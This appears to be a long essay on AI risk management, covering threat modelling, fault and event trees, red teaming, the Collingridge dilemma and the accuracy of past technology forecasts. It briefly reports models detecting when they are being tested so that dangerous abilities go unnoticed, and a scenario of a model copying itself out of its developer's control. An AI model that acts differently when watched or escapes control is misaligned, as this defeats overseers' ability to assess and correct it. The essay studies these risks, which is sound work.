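A threat model can be as short as a sentence, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask for much more in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They define risk modelling as combining scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, with risk estimation, which judges how likely and how severe the harm is. They describe threat modelling as the kind of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm.

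They list five things a well-formed scenario should include. For example, suppose a group of hospitals uses a general-purpose AI model to draft medication orders from doctors' notes.

| What the scenario states | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| The hazard that starts it | The model drafts an order for ten times the right dose |
| Conditions that already hold | Drafts go straight into the ordering system, and the drug is dangerous at that dose |
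| Intermediate events, in causal order | A busy doctor signs the order, the pharmacy fills it, and a nurse prepares the dose |
| Barriers that may work or fail | Dose-checking software, the pharmacist's review, the nurse's check at the bedside |
| The final harm | A patient receives an overdose |

A capability test would cover only the first row, by measuring how often the model gets the dose wrong. Touzet and colleagues complain that most public estimates of AI risk stop at about this point. They object to treating a capability score as the result when it should be an input to a risk model.

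### Fault trees and event trees

Forward methods start from a system or an initial event and trace what could follow. An *event tree* starts from one initial event and splits at each barrier into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is also a forward method, in which a team lists the ways each component could fail, along with the causes and effects. Backward methods start from a failure and trace its causes. A *fault tree* puts the unwanted event at the top and connects it to its causes through "AND" gates, where all the causes must occur, and "OR" gates, where any one is enough. A bow-tie diagram combines both approaches, with causes on the left of a central event and consequences on the right.

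The hospital scenario can be written as a short event tree, using invented numbers. Suppose the model drafts a million orders a year and makes the tenfold error in one of every 10,000, which gives 100 wrong drafts. For simplicity, assume the doctor signs them all. The software catches 90 per cent, the pharmacist catches 80 per cent of those the software misses, and the nurse catches half of the rest.

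| Path through the tree | Probability | Orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| The software catches the error | 0.9 | 90 |
| The software misses it, the pharmacist catches it | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 8 |
| Both miss it, the nurse catches it | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 1 |
| All three miss it | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 1 |

About one patient a year receives an overdose. To reduce that number, the hospitals need to know why the software misses one error in ten, and a fault tree can help. Suppose the software misses an error if the drug has no dose limit in its database (8 per cent of cases), OR if the patient's weight is missing (5 per cent) AND the software accepts orders without a weight (40 per cent). The second route has a probability of 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. If the two routes are independent, the software misses just under 10 per cent of errors.

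A *minimal cut set* is a combination of faults that is enough to cause the top event, but only if every fault in it occurs. This tree has two, and the missing dose limit matters most because it needs no second fault. Filling in the database would reduce the software's miss rate to 2 per cent and the expected number of overdoses to one every five years. The hospitals could do this without changing the AI model.

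Multiplying probabilities along a branch works only if each one accounts for the earlier failures. Suppose someone measured the pharmacists' 20 per cent miss rate in a trial without the software. In real use, pharmacists may trust the software and check unflagged orders less closely. If they then miss 60 per cent of the errors the software misses, the expected number of overdoses rises from one a year to three. Touzet and colleagues consider such dependencies one of the main difficulties in estimating AI risk. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on other events.

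### Where the probabilities come from

For deliberate misuse, Touzet and colleagues cite a simple formula from Wisakanto and colleagues (2025):

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose tests show conclusively that a model has a capability. If the chance that someone misuses it this year is 20 per cent, and the chance that the misuse causes serious harm is 5 per cent, the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent. Monitoring that halves the chance of misuse also halves this risk, although the model's test score stays the same.

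Other industries set limits on outcomes. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which makes it harder to show that a given safeguard is strong enough.

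Estimating risk from a test score depends largely on expert judgement. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, researchers showed cybersecurity specialists tasks of increasing difficulty that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Those answers are still opinions, but risk modellers can represent the uncertainty by giving each step a range instead of a single number, then running thousands of simulations with values drawn from those ranges.

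The ranges can be very wide. Suppose the hospitals know only that the software misses 5 to 20 per cent of errors, the pharmacist misses 10 to 60 per cent of those the software missed, and the nurse misses 30 to 80 per cent of those the pharmacist missed. The expected number of overdoses could then be anything from one every seven years to nearly ten a year.

So threat modelling also involves the guesswork that critics dislike in dark speculation. Its advantage is that each guess concerns one step, and measurements can replace some of the guesses. For example, the hospitals could put wrong orders through a training copy of their system and count how many the pharmacists stop. The AI developer can't easily do this because it doesn't run the hospitals.

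### Risks outside the chosen domains

A developer that tests four domains thoroughly may still miss a harm in a fifth. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on processes for finding previously unknown risks. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, but no company described an explicit process for discovering them.

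Other scores were also low. Across all criteria, the median was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and no company published probability or severity scores for its scenarios. No company scored above 10 per cent for feeding red-team findings back into its risk models. This may be the most awkward result for defenders of testing, because an unexpected discovery will do little to help a developer anticipate the next harm if its threat models stay the same.

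These scores measure published commitments, so a company with good internal practice but a sparse policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out research papers, including one from 2022 in which Anthropic described open-ended red teaming. They also assessed an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. The current version improves on it by requiring Anthropic to publish its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, but those criteria are not a way to find new risks.

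Defenders of testing can accept most of this. Stelling and colleagues themselves give open-ended red teaming as one way to find unknown risks, so the missing process could be another kind of test.

The criticism from Ziosi and colleagues is harder to answer in this way. They find that many frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on how people deploy it, although many harms emerge only when companies build models into products and use them at scale. With the same error rate, a model could be fairly safe in a hospital that has three working barriers against errors and dangerous in a clinic that has none.

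OpenAI accepts a version of this point for harmful manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks, such as influence operations, better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring still means observing a real system, so it fits the defenders' general approach, but it gives up one of their main advantages, the chance to fix a fault before release. The developer then has little or no lead time and has to hope that it notices the harm while it is still small.

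### How red teaming became narrower

AI companies mostly use the term "red teaming" for tests of finished models. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that this is only part of an older practice. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, American analysts used a red team to play the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army began teaching officers to question the assumptions behind a plan.

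Testers may also have gaps in their knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red teamers employed by companies know little about fields such as law, history or linguistics, and that most testing is in English. Such testers could easily miss a reply that is dangerous only in a particular culture or legal system.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how the project would affect different groups and what new problems it might create. The team might also imagine that the product works technically but fails socially. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a premortem before development begins.

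Anyone who accepts this remedy has given up the position that testing and threat modelling are enough, even if a developer calls all of it red teaming. At the first stage there is no system to test, and a premortem is a foresight method.

### Red teams without threat models

Testers are supposed to use the threat model to decide which faults matter. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams often omit this step. They draw on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team agrees the scope and the threat model with its client. The security papers covered more stages of a red-team exercise, but none reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do, so this is evidence about a research field more than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

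Without a threat model, a red team can spend its time on a failure that hardly matters. Sinha and colleagues mention the criticism that some studies measure how often a model produces forbidden material without asking whether a user could find the same material through a web search. A small rise in that rate may then look important even though it does not affect anyone's safety.

Those who think testing and threat modelling are enough recommend writing down a specific threat model, basing it on what real attackers do, and testing the whole product, including the ordinary software around the model. For psychological or social harms, they would bring in psychologists or sociologists. This approach is convincing for fraud or data theft, but it helps less with harms that have no attacker to study, such as a companion chatbot's users gradually withdrawing from their friends.

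### The case for better tests

Defenders can answer most of these criticisms by proposing a better test. If the domains are too narrow, a developer can recruit more varied testers and give them more freedom. If teams look only at the model, they can test the product in realistic conditions. If a company might test its own models too leniently, it can bring in outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

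In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case is no substitute for scenario building. Its writers look for evidence that a system is safe, and a persuasive argument can hide failures that nobody examined. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks safety cases would be more useful if their writers tried to show that the system was unsafe.

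A well-designed trial could detect some of the social harms that advocates of foresight emphasise. For the veterans' chatbot app, the department could introduce the app at a few clinics, leave similar clinics without it, and compare the number of counselling appointments a year later. The result would be much better evidence than a scenario. But a small trial wouldn't show effects that depend on scale, such as what happens to rejected job applicants when most employers screen them with the same model. By the time anyone could measure those effects, the system would already be in general use.

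Someone would also have to think of counting the counselling appointments. A defender of testing can reply that this takes a ten-minute conversation with an informed colleague, not a workshop with a facilitator. If so, developers need people who know how clinics and budgets work, but not a formal method. The reply is plausible for the veterans' app, where the danger is fairly obvious to anyone who has seen a budget cut. Informal conversation may not work as well for a general-purpose model, which people may use in thousands of settings that no single colleague knows.

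## The case that harms cannot be foreseen in time

A third position holds that developers cannot find many of the most important harms before release, whether they try to imagine them, as advocates of foresight recommend, or provoke them, as defenders of testing prefer. On this view, people learn what a technology does to society mainly by living with it, so developers should put less effort into predicting harms and more into staying able to correct mistakes. The view rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

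### Collingridge's argument

Collingridge begins with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. Someone must know that the technology has or will have them, and someone must be able to change it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the reasoning as a formal dilemma. Slightly expanded, it goes like this:

1. To prevent a harm, people need both knowledge of it and the power to change the technology.
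2. While a technology is young, they could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
3. Once it is in wide use, they can see the effects, but change has become slow and expensive.
4. So control is either badly informed or very difficult.

Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but he thought nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today these effects are well known, but changing the car is very hard.

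According to the second premise, even careful forecasting can fail. Collingridge thought that the developers of a new technology, unlike a gambler at a roulette table, can't list every possible outcome, let alone know the odds. He therefore expected little from methods that assign probabilities to outcomes. If he was right, pricing catastrophe scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, would give false precision.

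The third premise rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. Companies that compete to improve the same design stop looking for alternatives, and the experts who know most about that design often work for organisations that depend on it.

Forecasts can add to the problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and demand grows as predicted. Such a forecast would have a high hit rate even though it partly caused what it predicted.

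Collingridge's conclusion was more cautious than some later versions of it. He wrote that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves many cases where control is possible.

### Making mistakes cheap

Collingridge had little hope of better forecasts, so he looked for ways to make technologies easier to change. He recommended *corrigible* decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes people can find and fix quickly and cheaply, before they do much damage. He called the expense of fixing a mistake the *control cost*. When this cost is unknown in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money.

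He also identified warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These signs help predict how hard a mistake would be to fix, but not what the mistake will be.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this remedy. People often use the dilemma to argue for earlier and better foresight, but Collingridge drew almost the opposite lesson.

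### Why AI may be a hard case

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't choose most of its uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that the variety of uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. They cite a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. The study is better evidence against standard benchmarks than against testing in general, since the researchers found the problem by running a different test.

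Some abilities also become apparent only after release. Developers can't always predict how a newly trained model will behave, and a model may do better once users give it more computing time for each answer. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is in use.

The interval between models is also short. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A Delphi panel of the kind GO-Science recommends takes three to six months, during which a time horizon growing at that rate would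 increase by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.2.

Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model measured at that point had a time horizon of about five hours, and a model released two and a half months after it reached about 12. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. This was within Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours, but METR was using new, harder tasks by then, so the forecast may still have been too low.

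The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data under different assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The time horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So developers can make a reasonable guess at how capable next year's models will be. But Collingridge's argument is mainly about consequences, and developers can learn very little from a curve of task lengths about what hospitals, fraudsters or teenagers will do with those models.

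Frontier models are also becoming entrenched quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one model can spread to everything built on it, and fixing the fault disrupts those services.

### Release slowly, watch closely and plan for failure

Applied to AI, Collingridge's remedy suggests a programme with four parts: staged release, monitoring, incident reporting and plans for when prevention fails.

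A staged release, in which a developer offers a system to a few users before offering it to everyone, can limit harm that nobody foresaw. Suppose a companion chatbot has 10 million users, and a new feature seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month. If the company releases the feature to everyone and takes six months to notice the harm and withdraw the feature, 6,000 people are harmed. If it starts with 5 per cent of users, 300 are harmed, or 600 if it takes twice as long to notice and withdraw the feature because there are fewer cases to notice.

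Trying a feature on a small share of users works less well for harms that are rare or appear only at scale. If a feature harms one user in 5 million each month, a three-month trial on 5 per cent of 10 million users has about a 74 per cent chance of producing no cases.

Monitoring can find harms after release, and incident reporting lets one company learn from another's failures, but both have to be fast. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that when harm spreads and cascades, an intervention based on full information may come too late to be effective. In its example, a widely used automated trading tool has a flaw, and human reviewers could not check every firm that uses it, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its own faults. Several jurisdictions now have incident-reporting rules for AI, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge how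 useful they are.

The last part of the programme is based on the assumption that some harms will not be prevented. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. One neglected case is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

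Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. They might find, for example, that an AI company expects its cloud provider to cut off a rogue model while the provider is waiting for an order from the government. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met.

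This is a practical idea, but it still requires foresight, because someone has to write the scenarios. Mengesha acknowledges that the plans depend on anticipating failures that haven't yet happened. Mengesha also doubts that AI governance can rely on learning by doing, because the potential harms are so severe and the time to respond is so short. That is a serious problem for Collingridge's approach, which depends on surviving each mistake and learning from it.

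Bengio and colleagues find little evidence yet on whether most measures for helping society withstand and recover from AI-related harms are effective. Cybersecurity incident response is one of the more mature measures.

### How new is a new technology?

Critics reply that ignorance is a matter of degree. Croy compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990. Nobody could have predicted everything that would follow from electric cars, but by 1990 people knew a great deal about roads, batteries and drivers. Croy argues that most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Collingridge partly agreed, since he thought people could avoid big mistakes by studying similar earlier decisions.

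*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, develops this reply by separating new technologies from new ways of causing harm. A factory may use a new process and still emit a familiar pollutant that regulators understand and know how to limit. The hardest environmental cases have usually involved a newly discovered mechanism, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

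Some AI harms pass this test easily. Romance fraud is an old crime that chatbots make cheaper to commit, so a developer can foresee this kind of harm without knowing when it will become common. That may be enough to justify building a detector. But the article also lists two kinds of technology whose risks are hard to manage: those whose effects depend mostly on how people respond, and those too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. Companion chatbots fit the first kind, and the article names AI as an example of the second. So the reply works well for individual misuses of AI but less well for gradual social change.

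The same article questions how much early ignorance matters if control is strong. Collingridge considered nuclear power a prime example of his dilemma, but the article judges the industry's safety record a success, despite Chernobyl. Engineers could not calculate every path to an accident, but they could add layers of protection at a fairly small number of plants run by competent organisations. The article concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers allows some of the same control, because the developer can monitor it and switch it off.

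### Deciding what to watch

Croy's other objection is that the remedy itself requires foresight. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have known to measure it, or estimated what the monitoring would cost and how much damage it might prevent. Correctable designs are often more expensive, so a developer has to decide how much correctability to pay for. Croy argues that this decision requires at least a rough prediction of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be.

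Collingridge was partly right that people can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone. An AI model behind a company's own interface is easier to withdraw than one whose files anyone can download, whatever harm it turns out to do. But the company can't work out from this comparison how much revenue to give up for the safer option, or which records to keep.

Open-ended monitoring is a partial answer. A complaints line can pick up harms that nobody listed in advance if the victims notice them and know what to blame. A parent may well report a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. Someone who has gradually stopped calling friends probably won't report anything, and the company will have no baseline unless it measured users' social lives before release. Monitoring for slow harms therefore takes some foresight, but only enough to list what is worth measuring, which is much easier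 to produce than a forecast.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Some decisions cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot recall the copies. *The Moral Check* (2026) similarly points out that taking down an online repository does nothing about modified versions that nobody is monitoring. Collingridge would presumably have advised against such releases unless the case for them was very strong. But open weights also let outside researchers study capable models, so refusing every irreversible step would prevent some of that research.

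Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge's criteria, if taken seriously, could stop the development of new technologies. They also find him vague about what counts as "early" and "late". This vagueness may leave some room for hope about AI, because a developer that releases a new model every few months gets repeated chances to change its design, even after the product line is well established. It can't so easily undo the habits that users have formed.

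*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: keep regulation flexible enough to adapt, or try to predict possible futures as early as possible. A developer can do both, and the sensible balance depends on the harm. Staged release and a quick way to withdraw a feature suit harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. Foresight is more useful when the harm appears slowly or the decision is permanent, if it can identify such harms reliably.

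### The facts in dispute

Whether it can is a factual matter, and the three positions disagree about four things that evidence could help to settle:

1. **Did past efforts foresee real harms?** If assessments of earlier technologies named specific harms while there was still time to act, Collingridge's premise about early ignorance is too strong.
2. **Do the methods beat unaided judgement?** A defender of testing may suspect that a short talk with an informed colleague would do as well. Only controlled comparisons can settle this.
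3. **Do they add to testing?** Advocates expect foresight to find harms that red teams and threat models miss. To show this, someone would have to apply the different approaches to the same AI system and compare the results.
4. **Does anyone act on them?** A company that ignores the warnings from a foresight exercise may ignore incident reports as well, so a poor record here would also count against relying on monitoring.

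## How well past assessments predicted the consequences of technology

Collingridge thought that people know too little about a young technology's effects to justify changing it. Researchers have tested this by comparing old predictions with what happened, for new inventions, the social effects of the telephone and the environmental effects of construction projects. The predictions' success rates range from under a third to about four-fifths, but much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

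### Inventions are easier to predict than effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to it. Predictions about a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is discouraging for AI developers, because the harms they want to anticipate are mostly effects on society.

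Forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field made no difference. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) mentions a later test in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate a technology's success. These results suggest that a foresight exercise loses little by including people who aren't engineers, but they also give a company less reason to trust a panel just because its members are distinguished.

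The forecasters Wise studied worked before the Delphi panel or the futures wheel existed. Their record therefore shows how hard it is to predict the consequences of technology, but not whether structured methods make it easier.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist whom some call the father of scenario analysis, took a more organised approach. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at Kahn's research institute and listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to grade the list. Each judge scored every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (roughly, "what were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, which required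 an average score of 2 or lower.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with at most about 50 per cent in each of the other eight fields. The judges gave some of their best scores to the forecasts of cheap, high-capacity communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

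Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, and forecasters could extend the trend. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data.

AI capabilities have also followed a fairly steady trend, as METR's time horizons show. But "pervasive business use of computers" is a forecast about adoption, and someone could have made it in 1967 without suspecting that employers would use those computers to watch their staff. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often forecasters anticipated harm.

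Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed Albright's study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether Kahn and Wiener were perceptive or had put many obvious items on their list. They were probably very overconfident. They wrote that they would agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true, but more than 50 of the innovations didn't arrive in time.

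Forecasters can also be right about how people will use a technology but wrong about the technology itself. The Pew Research Center describes a 1982 study of teletext and videotex, which sent information to televisions or special terminals. The study predicted that these services would be fairly widespread by 1998 and that people would use them to send messages, shop and look things up. It was wrong about the equipment, but right about the uses and roughly right about the date. A reader of the study would have had good reason to worry about fraud in home shopping.

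Fye et al. tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and how far ahead it looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, but forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to name events that did eventually happen. Knowing that a harm is coming may be enough for a company to decide whether to build a safeguard, but the company also needs to know when the harm will come to decide whether the safeguard has to be ready before the next release.

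### What people expected of the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied forecasts of the telephone's social effects from 1876 to the Second World War to learn which had been good, which had gone wrong and why. According to Book and Frontani, he found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, asking both what a telephone could do and who would pay for it. Most forecasters gave little attention to the market.

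Many people misjudged what the telephone was for. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts how some early enthusiasts saw it as a way to broadcast. In 1893 an entrepreneur in Hungary started a telephone newspaper that offered news, stock prices, concerts and lectures, and it eventually gained more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later made this use of the telephone obsolete. An assessor in the 1890s could have concentrated on the dangers of telephone broadcasting and said little about private calls.

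Other forecasters expected the telephone to defeat crime. They were journalists and reformers, not the people who built the system or experts in law enforcement. This fits poorly with Wise's finding that specific expertise doesn't help. The reason may be that knowing a field helps people reject bad ideas more than it helps them come up with good ones, but one example isn't enough to tell.

Pool also found very few serious forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects by historians and social scientists. So the poor record partly reflects a lack of effort, as no office or budget existed for studying how telephones would affect people.

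Some of the broad predictions about the telephone look impressive today, but they would have given a telephone engineer very little to act on. Elon University lists several that Pool recorded, including that the telephone would help democracy, serve grassroots organisers, let people move out of cities and work more flexibly, and change politics and war. It notes that people later predicted almost the same things about the internet. Since the list fits two technologies more than a century apart, it probably reflects general hopes about communication.

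Book and Frontani applied Pool's approach to the internet. With a group of students, they collected 244 predictions from the years 1993 to 1995, mainly from *The New York Times*, *Wired* and other popular publications. They sorted the predictions into nine themes, including the economy, schools, the professions and the infrastructure the internet would need. Only one theme, security and privacy, was mainly about harm. Some writers predicted that the internet would not protect people's privacy. But the collection shows what the press chose to print, which may be quite different from what a team looking for harms would have found.

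Even with hindsight, it is hard to say which predictions about society were right. Pool thought that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". For example, people did move out of American cities in the telephone age, but they also bought cars, and there is no way to observe how many would have stayed without telephones.

### Environmental impact statements

Predictions about a building site are easier to check. In many countries, a company or public body that wants to build something large must first publish an environmental impact statement, which predicts how the project will affect its surroundings. Auditors can later visit the site and compare the predictions with what happened. These statements contain the largest body of checked predictions about harm, and they are closer to structured foresight than a magazine article is because they follow a set procedure.

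A 1987 American audit compared 239 forecasts in 29 statements with what happened. About 30 per cent were clearly close to the outcome, and the auditor rated almost as many accurate mainly because they were vague. Relatively few forecasts were wrong, and even fewer impacts were unexpected.

An Australian audit published in 1991 covered only important predictions that were quantitative and testable. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

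The British results look much better. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. Of the 488 predictions that could be checked (56 per cent of the total), 383 (78.5 per cent) were accurate or nearly accurate.

| Audit | Predictions included | Result | What the result measures |
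|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 239, including vague ones | 30 per cent | Share clearly close to the outcome |
| Australia, 1991 | Only important, testable ones with numbers | 44 per cent | Average closeness to the outcome |
| Britain, 2000 (Wood and colleagues) | The 488 that could be checked, out of 865 | 79 per cent | Share accurate or nearly accurate |

The British figure falls to 44 per cent if the 383 successes are divided by all 865 predictions. It matches the Australian figure only by coincidence, as the two measure different things. Wood and colleagues could not check 377 of the predictions, mainly because of missing data, vague wording or timing. Some of those predictions may have been right. But a reader of a new impact statement doesn't know which predictions will be checkable, so 79 per cent is too generous as a guide to how far to trust the whole document.

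Suppose a statement predicts 100 tonnes of dust a year and the site produces 125. An auditor who sorts predictions into categories might call this nearly accurate and count it as a full success, while one who measures closeness might divide the smaller number by the larger and score it at 80 per cent. If the site produced 200 tonnes, the score would be 50 per cent. On that scale, an average of 44 per cent means that predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about two.

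The Australian predictions were also less accurate when they underestimated an impact, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Their accuracy averaged 33 per cent in those cases, compared with 53 per cent when the impact was as severe as predicted or less severe.

More encouragingly, the American and British audits both found that surprises were rare. Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that nobody had predicted across all 28 projects. Judged by hit rate and accuracy, the people who wrote impact statements seem to have been good at naming harms but much worse at estimating their size. Advocates of foresight care most about naming harms, because a developer can measure a harm once it knows what to look for.

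The same kind of exercise would probably work less well for AI, for several reasons. Auditors rely heavily on records, and people are more likely to record impacts that somebody predicted, so an audit could also miss a slow or distant harm that nobody listed. Wood and colleagues also looked only at projects that had received planning permission, which may leave out those with the most worrying or uncertain effects.

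Most construction projects resemble earlier ones, so an assessor planning for a new road can look up what happened near similar roads. Most of the effects will also appear close to the site. An impact statement for a new data centre would probably predict its noise, traffic and water use well, but nobody has comparable experience for predicting how the AI models running inside it will affect teenagers' friendships.

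### The Office of Technology Assessment's record

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on the consequences of technology, produced about 750 publications before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the agency by the Congressional Research Service, records that many people found its reports balanced and authoritative, while critics found them slow, costly and sometimes biased. These opinions don't measure the accuracy of the Office's predictions, which nobody seems to have audited systematically.

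*Evaluation designs for technology assessments and forecasts* (1977) made an early case for such an audit, arguing that the worth of assessments can't remain "a matter of faith". It proposes ways to evaluate single studies or compare several, whether the evaluation is planned in advance or done after the fact, and suggests judging usefulness as well as validity.

The Office's reports would have been difficult to audit. Peter Blair, an assistant director of the Office, explained that they seldom made specific recommendations and instead set out options and their consequences (Blair, 1994, in *Technology Assessment*). Congress created the Office to give early warning of a technology's effects, but over time its role widened to general policy analysis. Fye et al. found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than other forecasts but came true about as often.

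Three of the Office's reports on computing and communications give some idea of its record, though the sample is small and hindsight can make the reports look better than they were.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981) covers national computer systems such as credit-card networks, airline reservations and the FBI's crime records. The table compares its main concerns with later events.

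| Concern in 1981 | Later events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Systems would collect personal data without people's knowledge or consent | Online advertisers built large businesses on such data | Named |
| Employers could monitor calls, and electronic locks could record people's movements | Many employers adopted monitoring software | Named |
| Automated decisions on benefits could have hidden biases and reject unusual cases | Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people | Named in part |
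| Models of future behaviour could cost people credit, insurance or jobs | Lenders, insurers and employers came to use predictive scoring widely | Named |
| One failure could bring down connected systems "domino-like" | A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers | Named |
| Criminals would attack computers or use them as tools | Online fraud and extortion became large criminal industries | Listed, with little analysis |
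| Some people would lack the skills or money to use information services | Many poorer and older people had no internet access for years | Listed, with little analysis |
| A shortage of programming capacity would hold back new uses | The industry found ways around much of the problem | Largely a false alarm |

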